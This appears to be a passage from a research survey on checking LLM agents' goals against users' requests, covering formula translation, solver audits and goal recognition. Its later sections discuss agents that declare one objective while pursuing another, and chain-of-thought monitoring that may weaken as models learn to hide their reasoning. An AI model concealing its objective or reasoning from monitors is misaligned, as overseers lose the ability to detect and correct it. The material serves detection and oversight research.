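A search for clashes misses the photo case, but the guarantee test flags too much. A plan that makes tea with dishwater and a plan that floods the kitchen can both produce a cup of tea. Under that test, this makes "make me a cup of tea" misaligned, along with practically anything else people ask of each other.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives an idea of how many false alarms this would cause. It contains 205 scenarios in which a user makes a simple request and leaves something important unsaid. In one that is close to the photo case, the user says "Delete old documents to free up space" but doesn't mention that active projects and files without backups should be kept. The agent can't ask the user, but it can discover such requirements by looking around, for instance by checking the backup status before it deletes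 anything.

All 205 requests would fail the guarantee test, because each scenario tests a requirement that the request doesn't state. But the best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. For an agent built on that model, about 99 of the 205 warnings would have been false alarms, and a user who gets a warning for every request will soon stop reading them. The share of false alarms would probably be much higher in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one strong model failed, and newer models have come out since.

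The best model left at least one requirement unmet in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the top score, 50%, on the scenarios about irreversible damage. Many of the warnings would have been justified, but the test can't show which ones.

Writing down more of what the user wants helps only up to a point. Adding "keep every file that has no other copy" to the request protects the photos, but the agent may still free space by cancelling a colleague's upload. The expectation-alignment definition instead narrows the test by ignoring behaviour the agent would never choose. That works for an agent that reliably picks an optimal policy, but nobody has a list of what a language model would never choose.

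### Checking one plan

Checking the plan the agent proposes avoids most of these false alarms. The dishwater plan doesn't count against the request unless the agent proposes it.

Checking one plan also takes far less computation than deciding whether a goal is misaligned. To decide that, a program has to establish whether *any* plan achieves the stated goal while leaving some part of the real goal unachieved. This is a separate planning problem for each part missing from the stated goal, and determining whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. With 30 facts there are 2³⁰ possible states, more than a billion, and in the worst case the search may have to visit a large share of them. To check one plan of ten actions, the program starts from the current state, confirms each action's preconditions and updates the facts ten times, then compares the result with the goal. Planning researchers have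 standard software for this, such as VAL, which Sikes and Sreedharan used to confirm that each simulated user's plan worked in the user's model and failed in the robot's.

Checking an LTL goal gets easier in the same way. A program can evaluate the formula at each position in a finite sequence of actions, without considering any other sequence.

This saves computation, but the program still needs the real goal. If "the photos exist" is not among its facts, a plan that deletes them passes. But the user can react to a concrete plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan build on the common assumption that people who can't specify their goals properly can still recognise a state that satisfies them. Someone who would never think to mention the photos will probably object to a plan with the line "delete Photos 2019".

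### Agents that don't keep to their objective

All three tests assume that the agent acts on its stated objective. An LLM agent instructed to delete only files that have a copy elsewhere may still delete a file that has none, in which case the guarantee in the last row of the table no longer holds.

*4D-ARE* argues that goal-oriented methods do not allow for this kind of inconsistency. It also objects that these methods treat obstacles as exceptions, whereas an LLM agent's main requirements need to include a list of things it must not do. Its example is an agent that reviews the performance of bank staff and must never make recommendations about anyone's employment, promotion or pay.

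Obstacle analysis addresses the first complaint because it is designed for components that deviate. The second complaint overlooks the Avoid goals in KAOS, which are prohibitions. The bank's rule is an Avoid goal, and an obstacle is a way the agent might break it, for example when a manager asks which of two colleagues should keep an important client. Replacing obstacles with prohibitions, as *4D-ARE* proposes, removes the step of looking for such cases. The paper's evidence is also inconclusive, since it comes from a single pilot whose observations the paper presents as hypotheses.

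The complaint about consistency is a fair objection to the guarantee test, and a stronger one to the planning work than to KAOS. *Goal Alignment* assumes that every action has a fixed effect, and *Expectation Alignment* assumes an agent that optimises its reward. KAOS can accommodate an unreliable model by classifying its obedience as an assumption rather than a requirement. That classification suits a language model better because, although the model is software, an instruction in its prompt doesn't determine its behaviour as code determines a program's. The assumption can then have its own obstacles and, where there are records, a probability.

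Something else then has to impose the requirement. In KAOS, analysts attach goals to operations as required preconditions. For instance, the ambulance software can mobilise an ambulance only if it is available and within 11 minutes of the incident. The delete tool on the team drive could have a similar precondition, that the file has a copy elsewhere. The program that runs the tool calls could enforce this whatever the model's objective.

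## Can a user's request be turned into goals that a solver can check?

Every check described so far, including the precondition on the delete tool, needs a goal already written as a formula, but users write their requests in ordinary sentences. Formalization translates these sentences into logic or a planning language, and any mistake in the translation carries over to the solver's result.

Suppose the user of the team drive types, "Free up space whenever the drive is full, never delete files under legal hold, and keep the folders tidy." Four faults can affect the result.

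| Fault | Example on the team drive | Would a perfect translator avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | The formula permits deletion on a full drive but doesn't require it | Yes |
| Ambiguity | "Full" could mean that uploads fail, or that the storage service has sent its first warning | No, but it could notice and ask |
| Omission | The user wants to keep some photos and doesn't mention them | No |
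| No clear test | "Tidy" | No, until somebody decides what counts as tidy |

Better language models help mainly with wrong translations. They help less with goals the user never stated, such as the one about the photos, because a faithful translation of the request omits them too. They also help less with instructions such as "keep the folders tidy" or, in a request for party invitations, "keep it tasteful", because no formula corresponds to those words.

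### One misread word

The drive's two rules clash if F (the drive is full) and H (only held files remain) are ever true together. Whether this can happen depends on what "full" means. Suppose the legal department moves held files to its own storage whenever they would take up more than 85% of the drive. Then a drive that contains only held files is at most 85% used.

If "full" means 100% used, F and H can never be true together and the rules don't clash. If it means 80% used, the level at which the storage service sends a warning, they clash once held files alone take up 80% of the drive. A wrong reading therefore changes the verdict in either direction:

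| The user means | The formula contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% used | 80% used | The solver reports a clash that cannot happen |
| 80% used | 100% used | The solver misses a real clash |

If the translation uses F and H as bare letters and leaves out the 85% limit, the solver allows both to be true and reports a clash whatever the user meant. Somebody who knows the drive has to supply the limit, because it isn't in the request.

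Misreading "whenever" as "only when" is a more serious error. The storage rule becomes "always, if next D then F", which allows deletions after the drive fills up but never requires any. An agent that deletes nothing now meets both rules, so they no longer clash, but the instruction to free up space has been lost.

### Where "24.8% to 34.2%" comes from

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of their field. Their main evidence comes from language models' translations of text into PDDL, the standard language for AI planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations described the same problem as the text.

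Their survey followed PRISMA, a set of reporting rules for systematic reviews. They searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. One person did the original screening. Three of them screened the results of a repeated search in September. They agreed well with each other, but they found ten older studies that the first search had missed.

They then rated the evidence for each main claim on GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low. They rated the translation figure Very Low because it comes from a single benchmark in narrow domains and the underlying study has limitations. This rating means that the true figure is likely to be substantially different.

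*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from three toy worlds: a robot hand stacking blocks, a robot carrying balls between rooms, and robots painting floor tiles. The model receives a file that defines the possible actions and an English description of one problem. It must write a second file with the objects, the starting state and the goal. A program then fills in any facts that the goal implies, turns the file into a graph and compares it with the graph of a reference answer. Two differently worded files count as the same if their graphs match.

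GPT-4o, given no worked examples, was at the low end of the range with 24.8%, and Gemma 2 27B, trained on the benchmark's own examples, was at the high end with 34.2%. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files, and 94.4% of the files described a solvable problem. Most of them could therefore be parsed and solved but described the wrong problem.

Many of the errors had little to do with misunderstanding the text. The models kept declaring types for the objects in two worlds that have no types, probably because they had seen other versions of these worlds in training. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. A file also counts as wrong if a single fact in the starting state is wrong, even if the goal is right. An agent that can list the files on a drive doesn't need the user to describe the starting state.

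The benchmark has errors too. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) traces a group of failures to the templates that generate English descriptions of the floor-tile world. Some templates insert the robot's name where they should name the tile it is standing on, and others describe a mirror image of the grid. On 58 sampled problems from the faulty group, the Claude models Haiku and Sonnet both scored zero because they had translated the faulty text faithfully. On the other 42, Haiku got 22 right and Sonnet 40. Floor-tile problems make up 39% of the test set, so correct translations are marked wrong on perhaps a fifth of the whole set.

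Prompting also matters. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the share of correct translations on Planetarium from 26.7% to 41.7%. The low rating from Dantas and colleagues was therefore justified, and the figure is weak evidence about current models. There is still a gap, however, between files that planning software accepts and files that match the meaning of the text.

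### Translation into temporal logic

Planetarium's goals describe only a final state, but most rules in a request to an agent are about what may happen along the way. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents. They had each model translate each requirement five times and judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5 mini was right on the first try 63% of the time, and GPT 5.2, the best of the six, was right 83% of the time.

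These rates would be too low for a clash check, which needs every goal to be translated correctly. If each translation has an 83% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, every goal will be correct in 69% of requests with two goals and 39% of requests with five.

However, the errors were not independent. Two of the 15 requirements accounted for about 40% of the wrong formulas, while the models translated several others almost perfectly. One of the two in effect allows a manual override except under two conditions. Models often translated this as "if neither condition holds, the override is allowed." This formula doesn't restrict the override when one of the conditions holds, so it stays true even if somebody uses the override when it is forbidden. The other requirement lets the person who started a call talk and everybody else only listen, but many formulas covered only one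 of these roles.

Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that models find permissions, exceptions and differences between roles harder than long requirements with a clear structure. This is a problem for agents, because their users write many rules of this kind. For example, a user might say that the agent may delete files except those under legal hold. With the same mistake, this rule would become "always, if a file is not on hold then the agent may delete it", which leaves held files unprotected. The conflict with the storage rule would also disappear, because nothing would forbid deletion.

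Other studies report much lower accuracy. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system built for this task whose output matched the intended meaning in 27.8% of cases. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old models by now, scored between 7% and 15% on the same test. Automatic checks found that 86.2% of the system's formulas were well formed, could be satisfied by at least one behaviour, and were not trivially true. At least 58% of its formulas therefore passed all three checks but did not match the intended meaning. Andresel and colleagues raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 7.1% to 40% by restricting its output with a grammar and including similar examples in the prompt.

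These percentages are hard to compare because the studies count correctness differently. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts a formula as correct if exactly the same behaviours satisfy it and a reference formula, which a program can check. This check works only when both formulas use the same letters for the same things. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) notes that there is no common vocabulary when the letters come from the request itself, so it uses another language model to judge every formula that differs from the reference. Newcomb and Ochoa also let the models choose their own letters and accepted any version that a human reader found faithful. A new request to an agent has no reference formula or fixed vocabulary.

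Smaller pieces are easier to translate. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reviewed 35 papers and found that models were more reliable at writing short assertions about one point in a program than complete specifications. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) used models to turn rules about text, such as the format of an email address, into Python programs and into formulas for a solver. At best, the Python programs passed every test. A Python program can check whether one particular address follows the rules, but it can't show that no address could, so Chen and colleagues needed the formulas and a solver for that.

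The same trade-off applies to the drive. A model would probably write a correct short Python function to compare the agent's planned deletions with the legal department's holds. But that function would never detect that the two rules conflict when the drive is full of held files.

### An early combination of model and solver

SAT-LLM was an early attempt to find conflicts in ordinary-language requirements by having a language model translate them and a solver do the reasoning. Fazelnia, Mirakhorli and Bagheri (2024), in *Translation Titans, Reasoning Challenges*, used GPT-4 as the translator. Their example has three requirements:

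- The administrator approves transactions.
- Approving transactions requires access to a certain database.
- The administrator has no access to that database.

Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are contradictory. The solver, Z3, finds such contradictions and returns the smallest sets of requirements that produce them, so developers know which to revise.

Fazelnia and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated inconsistently. It used words such as "allow", "permit" and "stop" interchangeably, despite their different implications, and without guidance it could fail to group adding and removing under a general term such as "modify". They gave it a protocol with fixed terms, one verb per function and instructions to split compound sentences. On 55 requirements with 15 known sets of conflicts, the combined system found 80% of the sets and raised no false alarms. GPT-4 without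 the solver found 33%. The difference was largest for conflicts among three or more requirements, where the system found all four sets and GPT-4 alone found one. Four sets is a small sample, and the researchers had added three of the four themselves.

The system missed some conflicts between a requirement to stop an operation under a certain condition and a requirement that forbids the operation altogether. The two conflict only because an operation that never started can't be stopped, a fact that is obvious to people but probably missing from the formulas.

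The conflict in the administrator example also depends on a choice in the translation. The formula requires the administrator to approve every transaction and assumes that there is always one to approve. If the formula were "if a transaction arrives, the administrator approves it", all three requirements would hold if no transaction ever arrived, so the solver would report no conflict.

### The four audits in VERIMED

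*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) puts more effort into checking the translation. Its system, VERIMED, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine. The model has to use a fixed list of 85 variables, so two requirements can't use different names for the same pump. Most requirements have the form "if p then q". The domain constraints C contain background facts, such as that a flow rate is never negative.

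Z3 then runs four audits. In each one, it looks for a situation in which certain statements are all true.

| Audit | Statements that should be true together | What it means if no such situation exists |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | C and all the requirements | The requirements contradict each other |
| Vacuousness | C and p | The requirement never applies |
| Violatability | C, p and not q | Nothing could ever break the requirement |
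| Redundancy | C, all the other requirements, p and not q | The others already guarantee this one |

The dialysis requirements passed the first three audits, but the fourth flagged two of them as redundant. One of the two requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in a vein falls below a limit. Another requirement is that the pressure always stay at least 22.5 mmHg above this limit, and if that holds, the alarm is never triggered.

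But the alarm presumably exists for when the pressure does not stay there. The audit assumes that every other requirement holds, so it will tend to flag as redundant any safeguard against one of them failing. On the team drive, "never let the drive fill up" would make "warn me if the drive is full" redundant. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look at the requirement, not to delete it.

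The audits would miss the clash in the mine. VERIMED has no temporal operators, so the two goals become "if there is methane then the pump is off" and "if the water is high then the pump is on". A dry mine without methane satisfies both, so they pass the consistency audit. Methane and high water can each occur, so neither goal is vacuous. Each goal can be violated and neither follows from the other, so they pass the remaining audits too. The team drive's storage and legal-hold rules would pass for the same reasons.

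A fifth audit could catch such clashes. For each pair of requirements, the solver would check whether both triggers can occur together under the domain constraints and, if so, whether all the requirements can hold when they do. The dialysis machine's 39 conditional requirements form 741 pairs, which is not many for a solver. This audit would find only clashes between requirements whose triggers are true at the same moment, so it would miss the case where a court freezes the drive on Monday and the drive fills up on Friday.

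Hall and Eiers acknowledge that the lack of temporal logic is a limitation. For example, "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" becomes a statement about the machine's current state. This limitation matters more for agents than for alarms, because many of an agent's goals are about the order of events.

### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

VERIMED also checks for ambiguity by translating each requirement five times, with a setting that makes the model's output more random. For each pair of translations, the solver looks for a situation that one allows and the other forbids. If it finds none, the translations are equivalent, even if they look different. If it finds one, it returns that situation, called a witness.

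Formulas have to be compared by their logical meaning rather than their text. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model, but its formulas also varied the most in form, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways.

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. In one pair, the machine should use one air limit for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on how to treat a flow of exactly 200. Under another requirement, the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" after a certain point, which leaves open whether a pump that is already running may continue. The paper's exact counts are doubtful, because it lists 14 different translations for one requirement, but the five samples in its described method can produce at most five.

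On the team drive, some samples might translate "full" as 100% used and others as 80%. The witness would then be a drive that is, for example, 90% used. A program could ask the user a question that doesn't require reading a formula: "The drive is 90% used. Should the agent delete something?"

Concrete situations also help models. In a separate experiment, Hall and Eiers had Claude answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do, with up to five attempts to correct each answer. Without feedback, 55.4% of the final answers agreed with the formulas. Telling the model which requirements it had violated raised agreement to 80%, and adding a concrete counterexample raised it to 98.5%.

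VERIMED has the model rewrite the requirement until all the translations agree, without first showing the witness to a person. The user then sees the result. All 12 requirements reached agreement this way, but agreement does not mean that the model chose the right reading. One original requirement says that a pump delivers a blood thinner "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version says "at exactly the set rate" and omits the set volume option. A reviewer who sees only the rewritten version could easily miss the omission.

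The method also misses any ambiguity that the model always resolves in the same way. If the model translates "free up space" as deletion in all five samples, nothing indicates that the user might have preferred archiving. For the same reason, the method can miss consistent mistakes, like the one about exceptions that several models made.

### Mutations and round trips

Hall and Eiers ran two further tests of the translation. In the first, they made 256 altered versions of the requirements, based on types of fault reported in real dialysis machine incidents. The alterations included changing a limit and removing a condition. The solver found a difference from the original formula in 249 cases, or 97.3%.

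This result shows that the formulas are detailed enough to reveal a change in a requirement, but not that the original formulas are right, because the test uses them as the standard. An agent's user has no approved earlier version of the request to compare with.

In a similar test, the researchers rewrote each of the 64 requirements by hand to contain a plausible defect, and VERIMED translated the altered versions from scratch. Comparison with the originals detected 63 of them, while the consistency audit detected none. One altered requirement reversed the original, so that the machine no longer disconnected the patient's filter or sounded an alarm when the dialysis fluid was too cold, but all the requirements were still consistent with each other.

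In the second test, the model translated the formulas back into English and then translated that English into formulas again. All 64 new formulas were equivalent to the old ones. On 144 requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers, 135 of the new formulas were equivalent at first, and the other nine were equivalent after one round of repair.

A round trip can find errors that appear in only one direction, such as a condition lost in the translation back into English, but it can't detect an error that was already in the first formula. Suppose the user meant 100% and the formula uses 80%. An accurate translation back into English is "delete a file whenever the drive is at least 80% used", and translating that accurately gives the same wrong formula, so the check passes. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether a formula matches what the requirement's writer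 intended.

The intermediate English sentence is still useful if the user reads it. A user who meant 100% would probably notice "at least 80%", but would be less likely to notice an omission. Checking a request with three rules takes a few seconds, but checking a company's long list of standing instructions would take substantial work.

### Goals without a clear test

Even a perfect translator couldn't turn "keep the folders tidy" into a formula without adding something. Requirements engineers call such a request a soft goal. Van Lamsweerde explains in *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* that no behaviour simply satisfies or violates a soft goal, but one behaviour can satisfy it better than another. Goals about the quality of a system are not always soft. Confidentiality, for instance, has a clear test, which is whether anyone disclosed the information.

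An older approach from John Mylopoulos's research group uses soft goals to compare options. Analysts mark how each option affects each soft goal, from "++" for very positive to "--" for very negative. They then work upwards through the goal graph, labelling every goal as satisfied, denied, conflicting or undetermined.

Van Lamsweerde applies this to the meeting scheduler, which can find out when people are free by emailing them or by reading their electronic calendars. Email is more accurate but slower, and it bothers people more. For the goal of fast scheduling, email's slow replies count against it, but fewer meetings need rescheduling, which counts in its favour, so its label is "undetermined". By the top of the graph, both options are undetermined. The labels soon stop being informative, and they treat all soft goals as equally important.

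Van Lamsweerde's alternative is to use numbers. Each soft goal gets a fit criterion, which is a measurable statement of how far the system must satisfy it. For "as little interaction as possible", the criterion is at most four interactions per participant. The score of an option is then

score = 1 − |target − value| / maximum

Email needs two interactions per participant. With a target of zero and a maximum of four, it scores 0.5. Van Lamsweerde's first, rough estimates for all the soft goals are these:

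| Soft goal | Weight | Email | Electronic calendars | Assume ordinary working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fast collection | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Little rescheduling | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Few interactions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Email wins, mainly because accuracy has half the weight. Someone who cared more about speed could choose other weights and get a different winner.

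The same approach would work for tidiness on the team drive, but it would miss some of what users mean by "tidy". Suppose the measure is the number of loose files in the top folder, with a target of zero and a maximum of 20. An agent that leaves five loose files scores 0.75. An agent that moves everything into a new folder called "Misc" scores 1, even though few users would consider the drive tidy.

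A solver can check "there are never more than 20 loose files" like any other goal and look for circumstances in which it clashes with the rest. But whether the goals clash may depend on the number 20, as it depended on the meaning of "full", and the user never mentioned a number. The older labels avoid this false precision, but a "-" between two goals indicates only that one makes the other harder to satisfy. It doesn't identify circumstances in which they clash, so it can't replace a boundary condition.

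Weighted totals also let a gain on one goal offset a loss on another, which is wrong for a rule like the legal hold. Suppose the hold has a weight of 0.5, free space 0.3 and tidiness 0.2. Plan A deletes one of 100 held files and fully meets the other two goals, for a total of 0.995. Plan B keeps every held file and is fully tidy but frees only half the space needed, for a total of 0.85. Plan A scores higher, although it breaks the one rule the user stated as absolute.

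The legal hold should therefore stay out of the total. A program can first reject every plan that breaks a clearly testable rule, then use the scores to choose among the rest.

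## How can an agent's own objective be known before it acts?

A program can translate the goals a user typed, but nobody typed the agent's objective, so anyone comparing the two has to infer the objective from what the agent writes, what it has done so far, or the activity inside the model.

### What the agent writes

An agent often writes a task list before it starts, and many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each tool call. On the team drive, the list might be "find old files, delete the largest, report the space freed". A program can compare these steps with the user's goals, and a guardrail can use them to judge later tool calls. But the list reveals little about the objective, because an agent could write the same list whether it wants to make room for new uploads or wants the drive half empty.

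*GIST-CMTF* (2026) describes a system that works out a symbolic goal, one that a program can check, before the agent gets access to any external tools. The system builds on tool filtering, which shows an agent only the tools it needs for its goal. Filtering doesn't help if the goal is wrong, because the agent can then follow a valid sequence of tool calls to something the user never intended, which the paper calls wrong-goal execution. Checking the goal first can catch an agent that has misread the request, but it wouldn't catch one that declares one goal and pursues another.

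The chain of thought may reveal more. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way might not last. More recent evidence supports the warning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Both abilities make the written reasoning a worse guide to what a model intends, and OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the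 properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

An agent's written reasoning is therefore much better evidence that its objective conflicts with the user's than that it doesn't. If an agent writes that it will clear half the drive to cut storage costs, the user has good reason to stop it. But an agent that writes only about making room for uploads may still be aiming to cut storage costs.

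### Working backwards from actions

Even an agent that never mentions its objective has to take actions that serve it. Goal recognition uses those actions as evidence. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to do this with ordinary planning software:

1. List the candidate goals, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal G, find the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in the right order. Call its cost c(G, O).
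3. Find the cheapest plan for G that does not include them. Call its cost c(G, not O).
4. Subtract the second cost from the first: Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O).
5. Turn the difference into the probability of seeing these actions if G is the goal: P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(β·Δ)).
6. Multiply each result by the goal's prior probability, and scale the products so that they add up to 1.

The positive number β represents how strongly the agent prefers lower-cost plans. Δ is positive if the observed actions are a detour on the way to a goal, which makes that goal less likely. Δ is negative if avoiding those actions would be a detour, which makes the goal more likely. Mechergui and Sreedharan used a similar formula to infer a user's goal from the user's plan.

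Suppose the 100 GB team drive is full of old files, with 40 GB in the Projects folder and 20 GB each in Installers, Exports and Scans. Clearing a folder takes two tool calls, one to open it and one to delete its contents. The agent's objective may be to free at least 20 GB, as the user asked, or to make the drive at least half empty. The agent opens Projects first.

An agent that wants 20 GB can get it in two calls by clearing Projects or any other folder. The difference in calls is zero, so the probability of this first action is 0.5. An agent that wants the drive half empty can clear Projects and one other folder in four calls, but if it avoids Projects, it has to clear all three other folders, which takes six. The difference is −2, and with β = 1 the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. If both goals were equally likely at the start, the chance that the agent wants the drive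 half empty is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5), or 64%.

The table continues the example. Each pair of costs gives the cheapest plan with the observed actions, then the cheapest plan without them.

| Latest action | Costs if the goal is 20 GB | Costs if the goal is half empty | Probability of half empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens Projects | 2 and 2 | 4 and 6 | 64% |
| Deletes its contents | 2 and 2 | 4 and 6 | 64% |
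| Opens Installers | 3 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 65% |
| Deletes its contents | 4 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 81% |

The probability hardly changes until the agent tries to delete files that the user's goal doesn't require it to delete. A check can include a pending tool call, so the 81% is available before the agent clears Installers, but after Projects is gone.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. If the user thinks there is only a 5% chance that an agent would want the drive half empty, the last row gives 18% instead of 81%.

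### How much behaviour is enough?

In Ramírez and Geffner's example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six destinations, A to F. Its real destination is E, but it doesn't take the shortest path. Up to step 3, the most likely destinations are A, B and C. After step 7 they are C and D, and E stands out only after step 11.

The method was also tested on standard planning problems. In one set, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, which takes 10 to 12 actions. When a tenth of the actions were visible (about one), an average of 6 words tied as most likely. The average fell to 2.2 when half were visible and 1.1 when all were. The right word was always among the most likely, but the optimal planner used for these results took 20 to 35 minutes per problem on the computers of the time. A faster planner took less than a minute, but when a tenth of the actions were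 visible, the right word was never among those it ranked most likely.

An agent's objective is hard to infer from its behaviour before the agent does any damage. An LLM agent's first harmful action may be its second or third tool call, when there is almost no behaviour to learn from. The earlier calls are often searches and file listings, which would be useful for almost any goal.

Language models can replace the planner, but they also seem to be weakest early on, when they have seen only a few actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tested frontier models on standard goal recognition problems. The models were overconfident at this stage, and they performed worse as the plans and the lists of candidate goals grew.

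The method also assumes that actions have fixed effects and that the observer knows the starting state. It considers only the best plan on each side, no matter how many plans are equally good. In the example, four equally good plans free 20 GB and only one of them opens Projects, so a chance of one in four would be more natural than the 0.5 in the calculation.

Goal recognition depends most on its list of candidate goals, because it can only identify goals on that list. Nobody would include "keep the drive half empty" without already suspecting the agent of having that goal. Lists of obstacles have the same weakness.

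### Different objectives behind the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's objective from its observed behaviour, without needing a short list of candidate objectives. It describes the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and searches for a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) derives the set of all reward functions that fit a given behaviour, which always has more than one member. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another.

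Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent should do. Watching the agent in other environments can resolve some of it. An agent whose goal is 20 GB of free space and one whose goal is a half-empty drive will behave the same way if Projects is the only folder with old files. On a test drive that is 70% full, the first has nothing to do and the second starts deleting files. This kind of test is easier with an LLM agent than with a person, because its developers can run as many copies as they like on invented drives.

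Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found an ambiguity that more environments don't necessarily remove. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. If the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, any reward at all fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Here are three explanations for an agent that deletes old files whenever the drive is full:

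| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Free space is good | Chooses the best action |
| Free space is bad | Chooses the worst action |
| Nothing is good or bad | Deletes old files when the drive is full, whatever the reward |

All three explanations predict the same actions, so no test drive can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The second row is almost as simple as the first, because it only reverses the reward and the choice, and the third may be simpler than both. Their argument is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language, and they admit that the result fails in some contrived languages. They were writing about machines that infer human preferences, but the mathematics is the same when people infer a machine's.

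An observer therefore has to assume something about the agent's rationality that its behaviour alone can't establish. Assuming that the agent is roughly competent is reasonable for a commercial model, and it rules out the second row. Many methods also assume that mistakes are random and that the agent is less likely to make those that set back its objective more, as in the formula with β. That works badly when an agent makes the same mistake repeatedly. If it deletes recent files because it always misreads the dates in file names, an observer using such a method may conclude that it wants recent files gone.

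### Learning formulas from a log

A solver would need the objective as a formula rather than a table of rewards. Programs can learn LTL formulas from recorded behaviours, called traces. Usually, the program receives traces that the formula should accept and traces that it should reject, then searches for a short formula that separates them.

An agent's log records only what the agent did, so it contains traces that the inferred formula should accept but none that it should reject. A formula that is always true fits any such log but gives no information about the agent's objective. To avoid that result, the program that infers the formula needs a rule that favors stricter formulas, or a person has to supply examples of what the agent would never do.

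Suppose the log covers three months in which the drive often filled up (F) but never contained only held files (H). The log fits "always, if F then next D". It also fits both "always, if H then next D" and "always, if H then next not D", because a rule whose trigger never occurs can't be broken. Three months of good behaviour therefore don't show what the agent will do when only held files remain, which is when the user most needs to know. Boundary conditions describe unusual circumstances, so most logs will lack examples of them.

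The solver can at least identify which test to run. Once it has found "eventually (F and H)", a developer can fill a copy of the drive with held files and see what the agent does. The result is evidence about that situation, provided the agent behaves in the test as it would on the real drive.

### Experiments with language models

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) measured how much of an agent's assigned character can be recovered from its actions. They gave Llama 3.1-8B one of 36 profiles and had it play through encounters in a grid world. Each profile combined a motivation (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good". They then trained classifiers on about 1.2 million recorded steps from 10,338 episodes.

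The classifiers identified the motivation correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, but the best classifier identified the moral outlook in only 34%, compared with 11% for random guessing. According to Starace and Soule, motivation is easier to identify because it shows directly in what an agent collects or avoids, whereas an agent may help a stranger out of kindness or as a calculated investment.

That is encouraging for simple objectives, but the conditions were very favourable. The classifiers had only four motivations to choose from and thousands of labelled episodes, and episodes averaged about 116 steps. They were less accurate on behaviour from other language models. They were also scored against the profile in the prompt, which may not be what drove the model. In one episode, an agent with the profile "chaotic evil" reported a cruel prison warden to the authorities. Starace and Soule suspect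 that the model's safety training caused this.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the objective in the prompt competes with something else. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in a maze. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference to how well it did, which suggests that it was heading for the goal. They then added a useless key. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs.

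Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the instructions. If so, an observer who inferred the agent's objective from the prompt alone would miss part of what determines its behaviour, and one who inferred it from actions might wrongly conclude that the agent wants keys.

### Inside the model

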